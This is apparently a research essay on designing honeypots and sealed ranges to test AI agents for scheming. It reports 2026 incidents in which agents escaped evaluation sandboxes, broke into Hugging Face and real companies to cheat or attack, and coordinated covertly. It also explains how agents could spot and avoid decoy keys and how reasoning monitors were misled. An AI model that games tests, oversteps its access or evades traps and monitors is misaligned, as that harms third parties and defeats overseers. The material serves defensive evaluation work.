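In a honeypot, the machine, the task and the bait all have to be believable. The evidence supports improving the task first. Removing the conflict made Ivanov's scenarios convincing, and rewriting the shutdown scenario made it more believable than adding real code and tools did. Souly and colleagues point out that models may unavoidably have some suspicion that they are being tested, since they rarely handle such high-stakes work in practice. They add that a model given the same task in real use would also be suspicious, so the test would still be a fair guide to its behavior there.

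Honeypots have an advantage here because they don't need a dilemma. An agent that finds a stray key in a nearby folder while fixing a failing test is doing routine work, with no threats or conflicting instructions. A developer who adds a shutdown notice to strengthen the temptation loses much of this advantage.

The bait probably comes next, although researchers have measured it least. On a set of honeypots that peralice helps to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and its rate was close to zero in almost every environment. But it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with flaws that its makers hadn't intended. This is only one task, but the result is consistent with a model that has learned to recognise planted shortcuts and still takes accidental ones. If so, a more realistic machine won't help unless the bait also looks like an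 accident.

Using a real machine matters more once the task and bait are ordinary, and more still with the newest models. Real prompts, tool definitions and code are a good place to start, since they produced most of the measured gain and carry little risk. The next step is to run the agent's commands on a copy of a real project. Whether a complete network or cloud account would help further is still unknown, because none of these studies put the same task and bait on both a real machine and a simulated one. Siren's 1,700 fixed scenarios would suit that comparison well. Anthropic could have a model generate the sandbox's outputs, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether Claude becomes more suspicious.

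## What harm can a real trap do, and how is it contained?

Real machines carry a risk that simulations don't, because an agent's commands can take effect somewhere its developer never intended. In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that this had happened during their security tests. Most of the tests relied on a boundary between working machines and the internet, as a sealed range does, though none was a honeypot.

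### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have. In its first statement, OpenAI called the test environment highly isolated and said the only network access was for installing software packages through an internal service.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. They gained full control of one server and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

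The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion, based on about 17,600 recovered actions, that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the only customer-facing data the agents compromised was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Most of the agents already had the answer that would have earned full marks, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it.

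Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI's alarm came on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

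OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet and leave messages for other agents in a shared internal service. When heavy use by agents brought the service down on July 4, the people who handled the outage didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

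The company now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It is also building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access.

### Claude models in real companies' systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, the security lab that later tested tripwire warnings on agents. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

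In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

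Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed at the time, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed either. The earliest run dated from April, and Anthropic found the runs on July 24, a day after it began looking. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

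In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models reasonably believed what they had been told. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and read the evidence selectively, in ways that favoured carrying on. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns. A trap's safety therefore can't depend on the agent noticing that it has got out.

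Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Siren's six models and 1,700 scenarios make more than 10,000 runs, so at that rate a test of its size would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one such incident. This is only an illustration, because the rate depends on the boundary and the task, and Irregular's tests ordered the agents to attack something.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When outside evaluators test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, it now asks them to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, state what is in scope, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the agent goes out of scope.

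Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company disabled the affected evaluation and is setting up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. The company estimates that such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular didn't give a total number of incidents, and that models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests.

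### Attacks launched from the trap

The most serious harm a trap can cause is an attack on a third party. The Honeynet Project, Spitzner's research group, called the defence against this data control, meaning limits on what an intruder can do to others from inside a honeypot. The project gave it priority over data capture, the recording of what the intruder does. Its early networks allowed a small number of outbound connections and blocked the rest. Later ones could also alter known attacks on their way out so that they arrived but did nothing. Blocking all outbound connections would have been safer, but intruders expected to download their tools, and one who couldn't might have become suspicious and left.

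Both methods suit AI agents poorly, as UK AISI found in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

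A limit of ten connections would still allow messages like these, and a filter for known attacks would not block a politely worded one. Blocking everything except a list of permitted destinations is much safer, but each destination on the list is then part of the boundary, however harmless it seems. OpenAI's test environment had only one exception, for installing software, and its isolation still failed.

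Agents can also use a shared service to communicate with each other. OpenAI's agents divided up work through the messages they left, and some described themselves as a swarm. In UK AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. In a honeypot, this would also spoil the measurement, because one agent could tell the next which key was bait. So each run should start from a fresh copy of the range, with no place where one run can write and another can read.

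### Keys and names that lead to something real

A decoy key might still give access to something even if it is in a separate account and a policy denies it everything, so the owner should test it before planting it. The owner should try the most damaging actions with the key, such as reading stored files, creating a user and starting a machine, and confirm that AWS refuses each one. The test should also set off the alarm. It can't cover every service, so the separate account remains the main protection.

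In a sealed range, where the key often gives real access, the limits have to apply to the whole account. The account should contain only test resources and have no trusted links to other accounts. AWS lets an organisation limit what anyone in one of its accounts can do, including administrators. It is also worth capping the size and number of machines, since an agent with administrator rights could otherwise run up a large bill.

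A made-up name in a trap can also point to a real system. Irregular usually checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to anyone, but it missed the domain that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked. Irregular recommends repeating the check before each run, because people register new domains all the time. It is more reliable for the trap's owner to register every domain that appears in it and keep the registrations current. Names reserved for documentation, such as example.com, are also safe, but a model will recognise them immediately.

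On a connected network, the agent can also find real keys that other people have left exposed. On July 10, OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them with each other. The owner of a trap can remove the permissions from a planted key but has no control over keys like these. An agent might ignore the decoy, take a stranger's key, and do real damage without setting off the alarm.

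### Real data in the bait

Kissane and colleagues found that real prompts, tools and code made a test much more convincing, which gives developers a reason to copy material from their actual work. That material may contain customers' names or working passwords. A trap should therefore use only invented data, and its owner should search any copied code for secrets before using it.

Leaked data can also spread beyond the agent. During the Hugging Face incident, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it.

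Synthetic records can include canary tokens. A token from a hosted service such as Thinkst's can't raise an alarm inside a sealed range, because the alert has to travel over the internet. The range therefore needs a local alarm for its bait. A hosted token is still useful, because an alert from it means the data has left the range.

A range can disclose real information even if every file in it is invented, as UK AISI found when its sandboxed agent identified the institute. If such an agent escaped, it would take that information with it.

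### Stopping honest work

Irregular found false alarms hard to avoid in its tests, because an agent ordered to attack constantly produces suspicious records, and ordinary monitoring software flags most of them. A honeypot built around a maintenance job should produce fewer false alarms, since repairing a software test rarely involves scanning a network.

A staged response limits the harm from mistakes. If the agent only reads the bait, the system records it. If the agent tries the key, the system suspends the run and asks a person to review it. If the agent does anything further with the key, or tries to cross the outer boundary, the system ends the run. Suspending a virtual machine preserves its memory and files, so an agent that did nothing wrong can continue from the same point.

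With fast agents, it matters whether the pause comes before or after the investigation. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the pace of the visitor to AWS's MadPot sensor, an agent could take about 220 actions in that time. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. Anthropic's new monitor already does this in the company's high-risk evaluations, where it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

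Pausing the agent first does almost no harm in a sealed range, because nobody is waiting for the work. In live work, a pause can cause damage, for example if the agent is halfway through changing a database, so withdrawing one permission is usually a better automatic response there.

### Privacy and liability

Security researchers and lawyers have discussed the legality of honeypots since the early 2000s, mostly in terms of entrapment, privacy and liability. Entrapment matters least here, because it is a defence for someone whom the authorities induced to commit a crime, and a company testing its own agent isn't prosecuting anyone.

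The privacy risk depends on whose communications the trap records. US wiretap law restricts the interception of communications but makes exceptions for consent and for providers protecting their own systems. A sealed range raises few problems, because the only traffic comes from the developer's agent. A honeypot on the internet may also record an intruder's exchanges with other people. In the European Union, a network address can count as personal data, so data protection law may apply to an ordinary alert that records one.

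AI agents can make such records much more revealing. The criminals' agents that sent their working memory to AWS's sensors were collecting other people's keys. Anyone who runs such a sensor needs to decide in advance who may read the records, when to delete them, and how to notify the victims.

Older discussions of honeypot liability mostly concerned an outsider who breaks in and attacks someone else from the honeypot, which at least gives the owner an outsider to blame. A developer whose own agent escapes has nobody else to blame, except perhaps a contractor. Computer misuse laws generally require intent or knowledge, so it would be hard to convict a developer whose containment failed by accident. The UK's law, however, also covers some reckless acts. Civil claims often depend on whether the developer took reasonable care, and after the incidents of 2026 a developer would struggle to argue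 that the danger was unforeseeable.

No court has settled how these rules apply to AI agents. The Record reported that the Irregular incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, but that it was unclear whether any authority was investigating or any affected organisation was considering legal action. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion into its systems before it knew the agents were OpenAI's.

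### A sealed design, layer by layer

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent would take and use a stray key while fixing a failing test. The agent works in a sandbox with one deliberate weakness. The key is in a second environment that surrounds the sandbox. The key opens a storage server there, which runs ordinary storage software and holds invented customer records. Nothing in the second environment can connect to the internet.

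UK AISI's SandboxEscapeBench has the same basic layout. According to AISI, each container, a lightweight sandbox, runs inside a hardened virtual machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) puts the item the agent must retrieve in the outer layer, which has no known vulnerabilities. Siren also has a sealed outer sandbox.

The boundary needs one exception, because the model runs on servers elsewhere. The program that passes the model's commands into the sandbox and returns the results should stay outside the range, along with the keys for using the model. Every action the agent takes then starts as a message through one narrow channel.

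One recorder copies the messages in that channel, and another records network traffic at the outer boundary. Both write to a system the agent can't reach. A monitor compares the records with a list of what the agent may do and triggers the shutdown if the agent tries anything not on the list. The shutdown has to close the channel and freeze the machines, because a program the agent has started will keep running without the model.

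| Layer | What it assumes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sandbox | The planned weakness leads only to the outer environment | Have a model look for other exits, under close supervision |
| Bait | The key opens only the invented records | Try the key on every system in the range |
| Outer boundary | It has no unknown flaws or forgotten connections | Before each batch of runs, try to contact an internet server that the team owns |
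| Recorders | The agent can't alter or overload them | Compare the two sets of records |
| Monitor | It judges actions without relying on the agent's explanation | Replay records of past incidents |
| Shutdown | The alarm comes before the harm, and nothing keeps running | Start a harmless program and time how long it survives |

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A trap's monitor should be given the boundary and should stop the run if the agent tries to cross it, whatever the agent's reasoning.

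The layers also have to fail independently. Suppose the outer boundary fails in one run in 1,000 and the shutdown fails one time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen in about one run in 100,000. But if the shutdown depends on an alert from the same firewall that forms the boundary, a single fault could let the agent out and block the alert, and the combined risk could be close to one in 1,000.

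The choice of task also affects the risk. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident were among those 198. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before running it. A honeypot may include impossible tasks on purpose, as Siren does, and these tasks need the strongest boundary.

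### When a restriction gives the trap away

Containment can make a trap less convincing. An ordinary machine can usually download software, look up documentation and check the time against a remote server. An agent that finds it can do none of this has reason to suspect a test. Irregular argues that some security scenarios need internet access because real attackers use it, and that without it these scenarios are less realistic.

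This argument is strong for tests of what an attacker could achieve, but weaker for a honeypot built around routine work. Many companies keep the machines that build and test their software off the open internet, and coding agents often work in sandboxes with limited network access, so a developer can choose a job in which the restriction is normal. The range can hold copies of the packages and documentation the job requires, so the agent has little reason to look for a connection.

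The 2026 incidents also suggest that a real internet connection may not convince a model that its environment is real, even though the connection exposed real organisations to attack. Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. The internal research model tested its connection at length and concluded that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. Both had been told that they were in a simulation, so an agent without that instruction might reason differently.

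The boundary can refuse a connection by ignoring the request until the agent's program gives up, or by rejecting it immediately. Company firewalls do both, so neither is very suspicious. The boundary can also return an invented web page, which may satisfy the agent briefly but must stay consistent if the agent follows a link. This page would have the same weaknesses as any other simulated tool.

Anthropic recommends telling the agent that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. This should help with realism as well as safety. The instruction remains true if someone has misconfigured the network, and an ordinary employer might well give it. However, it also makes the agent less likely to overstep, so a developer who wants to measure behaviour under vague permissions can't use it everywhere.

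Some safeguards don't make a test less realistic. Recorders outside the sandbox are harder to tamper with and harder to notice, and monitoring tools were among the details that made Claude suspicious in Ivanov's scenarios. OpenAI built a test of whether models would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. A developer who wants to know how a product behaves should leave such product safeguards on, which makes the test both safer and more realistic. They have to be removed only when the aim is to measure the underlying model, as in Siren.

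### Live decoys, sealed ranges and connected honeypots

A live decoy adds little new danger, because the agent already has its job and its access, and the decoy gives it no further access. The remaining risks are mostly a badly configured decoy key or an automatic response that interrupts legitimate work. But a decoy doesn't restrain the agent either. If the agent ignores the decoy and uses a real key, only the company's existing defences can stop it.

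A sealed range creates a new danger by encouraging an agent, often one without its usual safeguards, to cross a boundary. Almost all the risk depends on whether the outer boundary holds. The developer can test that boundary in advance and stop every run without affecting customers, which is impossible with a system people are using.

A honeypot connected to the internet exposes people who never agreed to take part. UK AISI's test is the closest case, although its agents were given a cybersecurity challenge and were not told to avoid using the internet to act on real targets. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. An agent with a maintenance job would probably do so less often. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Internet access used to be the default in UK AISI's cyber tests. The institute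 now requires researchers to justify it and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

Traps for outsiders' agents have to be on the internet, where those agents can find them. Their owners can reduce the danger by imitating services, as AWS does with MadPot, so that a visitor gets very little it could use to attack anyone else. Developers testing their own agents choose where the agents start, so they rarely need to risk putting a trap on the internet.

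## What does it cost to keep a trap believable over time?

A decoy starts to go stale soon after someone plants it, because the company around it renames services, rebuilds machines and replaces keys while the decoy stays the same. The owner of a sealed range has to clean up after every run and still leave a system that looks as if people have worked in it for years.

### What gives a decoy away

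Lack of use is the simplest sign that a key is a decoy. A decoy key is meant to stay idle, because any use sets off its alarm. AWS shows an account's administrators each key's last-used date. In a busy account, programs use most keys every day, so a key that has been idle for seven months stands out.

Other decoys have names that give them away. If a company names its accounts after a service and a region, such as billing-eu-deploy, an account called admin-backup looks fake. TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception* warns that decoys look artificial when they don't fit their context. It also warns that copying real systems too closely can reveal how the company names and arranges those systems.

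Some decoys carry a known mark of the product that made them, which is how TruffleHog recognises Thinkst's free keys. Snare's fake login profile contains the address of the project's public server, so an intruder who knows the address can skip the profile unless the defender runs a private server. Default settings cause the same problem on a larger scale. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots run by language models, cites researchers who wrote 20 signatures for the default replies of open-source honeypots and found more than 19,000 such honeypots on the internet.

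A newly built decoy also lacks the old logs, abandoned files and command history that build up on a computer people work on. Praetorian, a security company that sells decoy cloud environments, calls a set of resources with no audit trail a dead giveaway.

The last sign of a trap is an answer that changes between visits, for example when a simulated file has a different size the second time an agent lists it.

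### Why an agent can compare better than a person

Each of these details is weak evidence alone, since real companies also have idle keys and badly named accounts. But an agent that lists every key in the account, instead of looking at a dozen as an intruder might, can work out what is normal there and tell whether an idle key is unusual.

Suppose an account has 2,000 keys, ten of them decoys. An agent requests the date of last use for every key and finds that programs used 1,960 within the past month. The ten decoys are among the other 40. The agent can't tell which of the 40 are decoys, but it can avoid every decoy by leaving all 40 alone, which gives up only 2% of the keys. With a short script, it could repeat the comparison for names, ages and permissions within minutes.

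People use the same method less thoroughly. In one exercise, professional red-teamers looked for machines that looked or behaved unusually and assumed that those were decoys. Before a later phase, they received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. They still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected. They avoided detection because they knew what set off an alert, but they had to use older, slower methods to do it.

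An agent can compare only the records its permissions let it list. An attacker that avoids idle keys will also miss real keys that were forgotten, and those with broad permissions are valuable. The agent also has to think to check. In tests by Cordeiro and colleagues, agents recognised most honeypots only when their prompt explained the known signs.

A developer's own agent may have more opportunity to spot a trap than an intruder does, because it can work in the same folders every day and keep notes between sessions. Over three months, it could notice that one file never changes and that nobody mentions it.

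### The upkeep each tell demands

| Tell | Upkeep | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Key unused for months | Use the key on a schedule | The owner has to filter out its own alerts |
| Name that doesn't fit | Rename the decoy when the company changes its own names | A close copy teaches an intruder the real naming scheme |
| Known mark of a provider | Issue keys from a private account and change default settings | The owner has to run the monitoring |
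| Machine without history | Add old files and logs, and keep ordinary activity going | The activity has to last as long as the trap |
| Answers that change between visits | Save every answer and every change | The record grows with each visit |

Using the key on a schedule sets off the alarm. The owner can configure the monitoring system to ignore requests from one machine at one hour, but an agent on that machine could then use the key at that hour unnoticed. The scheduled program should therefore run somewhere no agent can reach.

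Rotation, the regular replacement of keys, also takes work. If a company replaces its real keys every 90 days, a two-year-old decoy will be the oldest key in the account, so the decoys need replacing on the same schedule. For 200 decoys, that means about 811 replacements a year, or nearly 70 hours of work at five minutes each. Someone would also have to update the private list of where each decoy is after every replacement.

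Decoys planted by hand also disappear as companies wipe and reinstall laptops, according to GitGuardian, which sells honeytokens, in Help Net Security's *Product showcase*. GitGuardian considers a decoy that quietly disappears after three months worse than none, because the security team still believes it has coverage. If a company reinstalls 5% of its laptops each month and nobody replaces the decoys, about 54% of the decoys will be left after a year.

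Since June 2026, GitGuardian has planted decoys through the software that companies already use to manage their laptops. GitGuardian says that a dashboard shows which machines have a decoy, and that the software replaces a missing one the next time it synchronises. A customer could check both claims by deleting a decoy. An agent could also delete one, and if the file came back, the agent would learn that someone was maintaining it.

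GitGuardian also argues that elaborate camouflage matters less than most defenders think. Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that steals credentials, searches the whole disk and tests whatever it finds, so it will try even a crude decoy. This is a fair point about programs that collect everything, as ARTEX does, but a developer worried about scheming has to plan for an agent that tries to avoid alarms.

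### Why deception technology stalled

Upkeep has held back deception products before. In 2018 Josh Zelonis of the research firm Forrester said large companies were lukewarm about decoys, which they saw as "just something else on their network that they have to deal with." A year later Augusto Barros, a Gartner analyst who had proposed the word "honeytoken" in 2003, advised companies to check vendors' claims about how many hours upkeep would take.

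Larger security companies then bought many of the specialists. In 2022 SentinelOne bought Attivo and Proofpoint bought Illusive, and decoys became a feature of products that protect accounts and laptops.

One of Tracebit's founders said on the mnemonic security podcast that an earlier employer had considered building decoys in-house for its large and constantly changing cloud environment, but shelved the project because it would take too many resources. Attackers later reached the company through a supplier, and the founder thinks decoys would have revealed the attack perhaps six months earlier. The founder now sells decoys, which may have biased that estimate.

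Newer products plant and replace decoys automatically, but somebody still has to prioritize them over more urgent work. A 2026 briefing on AI-discovered vulnerabilities by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and others listed deception ninth among 11 recommended actions. It suggested starting work on deception within 90 days, but starting most of the critical actions that week.

The benefits are also hard to demonstrate. Most organisations that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre surveyed in its 2025 trials of deception technology believed it could be valuable, but measurements of results were scarce. A decoy produces no alerts if nobody attacks the network or if the decoy has disappeared, so the team can't tell from a lack of alerts whether the upkeep is working.

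### Resetting a range without erasing its past

Testing on a sealed range takes many comparable runs. After each one, the owner has to undo everything the agent did but keep the invented company's history.

Tracebit describes doing this for its AWS range, the Deception Factory. Each environment imitates a company, the most complex being a pharmaceutical firm. An environment has about 300 resources, including access roles for applications and deployment, operational documents, backups, secrets and working code, which must all fit one account of the business. Tracebit can run 120 copies at once, or about 36,000 resources. It tests each technique ten times on every model, starts each run in a blank copy, and compares the results with a control that lacks the new technique.

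Several things went wrong while Tracebit was building the range. Agents recognised its fake AWS, some found footholds left by earlier agents, and some completed attacks that the scoring program failed to detect. A leftover foothold gives the next agent a shortcut, so later runs look more successful than they should. The scoring fault makes agents look less successful than they are and the decoys look better. A team that fixed only one of these two faults could easily mistake the other's effect for a real result.

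Tracebit argues that most teams test on a local setup or a single bare AWS account, and that this produces bad data, as it did when Tracebit tried it. The cheaper approach does make resetting easy. Pydantic, which makes tools for building AI agents, promotes LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS inside a container. According to Pydantic, a deployment that took four minutes now takes seconds, there is no cloud bill, and each run gets a new container.

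*Agent-Diff* (2026) uses a similar method in a benchmark of office tasks. Its agents work with the interfaces of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar inside isolated containers, which the researchers can start in an identical state every time, unlike live services, which change between runs. Identical starts are ideal for measuring an agent's skill. An agent that recognises the services as copies does little harm to that measurement, but it can spoil a honeypot run.

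Restoring a saved machine also leaves its dates out of step. If the owner saves a machine on March 1 and restores it on June 1, its clock shows June but its logs stop in March, so it looks abandoned. Moving every date in the logs forward by 91 days, exactly 13 weeks, keeps the weekdays right and leaves only a one-day gap. Moving them the full 92 days would close the gap but put Friday's work on a Saturday.

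The owner of a real cloud account can't fake every date in it. AWS records when someone creates a user or a storage area, and customers can't backdate those records. If a team builds an account this morning, parts of it will show this morning's date, even if its documents have older dates. An older account already has older creation dates, but the team has to clean it after each run and may miss something.

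One solution is to create many accounts in advance, let routine activity run in them for a few months, and use each account only once. Each run then has a real activity history and no traces of earlier runs, but it costs several months of cloud bills.

### Can software do the upkeep?

Praetorian estimates that building a convincing decoy environment by hand takes a week and that building ten takes three months. Its product, Knossos, extracts patterns from a customer's cloud account, such as word order in names, the usual types of machine and the ratio of private to public networks. It then generates a decoy account with the same patterns. Customers can add extra ordinary resources as camouflage, which makes the decoys harder to pick out but raises the monthly cost.

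Knossos also simulates activity over time. It writes backdated log entries that follow the customer's usual working hours, and a small program makes harmless requests on a schedule, with fewer at weekends. An agent that compared the invented entries with AWS's creation dates might still find a mismatch. Praetorian calls the results indistinguishable from production, but it bases its realism score on its own checks, which compare each decoy with the profile that generated it. An independent test would have to ask attackers to tell the decoy account from a real one.

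Tracebit gives language models a narrower role. In *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, Cox (2025) explains that people write and review a fixed template for each type of decoy, and a model fills in details such as the name. The company doesn't let models write the code that creates the decoys, because a mistake in it could give an attacker a foothold in a customer's account. Customers deploy the decoys from the same code as their other systems, so the decoys can change as those systems do.

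Cox found that models sometimes named decoys after a well-known customer's product lines, which they had learned about in training but which appeared nowhere else in the environment. Reminding the model to rely on the environment often fixed this. Cox also recommends showing the finished set of decoys to a model with no memory of creating it, once with a mention of deception and once without, so that the defender can make the same comparison an attacking agent would, before that agent arrives.

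Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, tries to measure the quality of generated decoys. PHANTOM takes a profile of an organisation, including its web domain, services, database and cloud region, and works these details into eight types of decoy, such as AWS keys and configuration files. Weinberg scores each decoy with a formula:

B = 0.20V + 0.30C + 0.20N + 0.30H

V is the score for valid format, C for how well the content fits the organisation, N for whether the secret values have realistic statistics, and H for human acceptance, each from 0 to 1. Across four invented organisations, 32 PHANTOM decoys averaged 0.778 and 32 decoys from generic templates averaged 0.576. The two methods scored about the same on format, but PHANTOM averaged 0.705 on fit, compared with 0.396 for the templates.

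The comparison is weaker than it looks because the scoring rules favour the kind of text the generator produces. PHANTOM inserts the organisation's names, and the rule for C adds points for those names and subtracts them for generic text such as example.com. The tests of whether software could detect the decoys also used simulated scanners.

The paper reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no people took part. H is also calculated by a rule, which puts more than half its weight on C. The 100% is the share of decoys whose total score passed 0.65. If H were 1, the formula would give PHANTOM an average of 0.83, not 0.78.

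PHANTOM's AWS keys also show how a scoring rule can miss an obvious sign that a key is fake. As described in the paper, the generator writes 21-character key identifiers, while AWS's have 20. The format check also requires 21, so the wrong length passes. Using a key that AWS never issued can't trigger an alert through AWS's log, so a defender would have to put a real decoy key under the names PHANTOM generates.

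The idea that context matters more than format is still plausible, and Praetorian and Tracebit both designed their products around it. But PHANTOM's profile is static, and Weinberg acknowledges that services get new names and teams reorganise. Weinberg suggests a future version that reads the current details from the code that defines a company's infrastructure.

### Where invented systems contradict themselves

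A language model can also run the whole decoy by generating a reply to each command. This should remove much of the upkeep, because there is no machine to age or rebuild, and an intruder has nothing real to break into. But the model has to keep track of everything it has made up.

Bridges and colleagues sort the signs that give honeypots away into four groups: the contents of the system, the way it responds, what it can't do, and combinations of these. Models help most with contents, since they can write varied and plausible files. They can't hide what network equipment reveals about the underlying machine, and they have trouble with programs that update the screen continuously. A model can also report that a download succeeded when no data has moved, and a visitor that controls the server at the other end will notice.

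Timing is another weakness. The survey describes one system that sometimes replied unrealistically slowly and at other times unusually fast. In another study it covers, five graduate students judged more than 1,400 GPT-3.5 replies and found only 52% convincing. Long and compound commands caused particular trouble. Current models would do better on single replies, but they wouldn't automatically stay consistent over a long series of them.

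Cost depends heavily on who visits. In one internet deployment in the survey, 99.2% of the activity came from simple scanning scripts, for which a fixed reply would have been enough. Honeypot designers therefore put a filter in front of the model, which also prevents a visitor from running up the owner's bill by sending many requests. Bridges and colleagues conclude that model-run honeypots are too expensive to use on scripts and not convincing enough to fool skilled people, which leaves AI agents as their natural target.

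*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 web services. A model simulated each service from a written specification, and an attacking agent tried to complete a specific task, such as deleting a table or changing an administrator's password. The agents were told that they might be facing a honeypot and could report one and leave. The researchers also ran the agents against working versions of the same services to measure how often the agents mistook a real service for a trap.

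On average, the agents recognised 24% of the model-run honeypots. They recognised simple honeypots with fixed rules far more often and left them sooner, after about 31 requests compared with 79 for the model-run ones. When agents recognised a model-run honeypot, they commonly cited inconsistencies in the service or replies that conflicted with earlier requests, and they repeatedly mentioned delays. Even the fastest of the five models running the honeypots took a median of more than three seconds to reply, and the slowest took almost 14.

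Memory also accounts for much of the cost, because the researchers' basic honeypot sent the model the entire history with each new request. Providers charge for each token, or word fragment, that a model processes. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the 80th request involves 40,000 tokens, and all 80 requests together involve about 1.6 million. Doubling the length of the visit roughly quadruples the total. The attacking agents still cost 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypots on average, partly because they did more reasoning.

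Vero and colleagues tried three ways to make the honeypot more economical. This table gives their results for honeypots run by Gemini 3 Flash against Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI.

| Version | Recognised as a honeypot | Functional tests passed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history with every request | 38% | 97% | 2.5 s |
| History only when a second model thinks it necessary | 66% | 61% | 8.8 s |
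| Fixed templates for some replies | 41% | 96% | 4.4 s |
| Reuse of replies from earlier sessions | 59% | 81% | 2.5 s |

Gemini CLI often mistook real services for honeypots too, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the percentages. Agents most often recognised the two versions that interfere with the honeypot's memory. If the second model wrongly leaves out the history, an agent can create a user and then get a reply that the user doesn't exist. A reply from an earlier session may describe changes that a different visitor made. Templates had little effect on how often agents recognised the honeypot, presumably because it used them for requests whose answers didn't depend on the past.

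Giving the honeypot extra instructions also made visitors more suspicious. When Vero and colleagues told it to persuade visitors that the service was secure, visits grew from 79 requests to 102, but recognition rose from 24% to 45%. Telling it to slip instructions to suspected AI agents raised recognition to 50% and shortened the visits.

*Honeyval* covers single visits to small services, with at most an hour for the coding agents. A trap that has to last for months is harder to keep believable, because the record of everything the model has invented must persist between visits. The most dependable approach is to store facts in an ordinary database and let the model supply only the wording, but this requires the owner to build part of a real system.

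### The cost of a usable run

A developer comparing a real trap with a simulation needs to count the runs that are worth keeping. If an agent voices suspicion, the developer may discard the run, since the agent's restraint may be a reaction to the test. The cost per usable run is then

C = (F/n + v) / (1 − s)

where F is the cost of building the trap, n the number of runs, v the cost of one run, and s the share of runs that the developer discards because the agent voiced suspicion. The top of the fraction is the average cost of a run, and dividing by 1 − s spreads the cost of discarded runs over the ones that remain.

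The figures in this example are invented.

| | Real trap | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost, F | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Runs, n | 600 | 600 |
| Cost of one run, v | $40 | $10 |
| Share discarded, s | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Usable runs | 300 | 120 |
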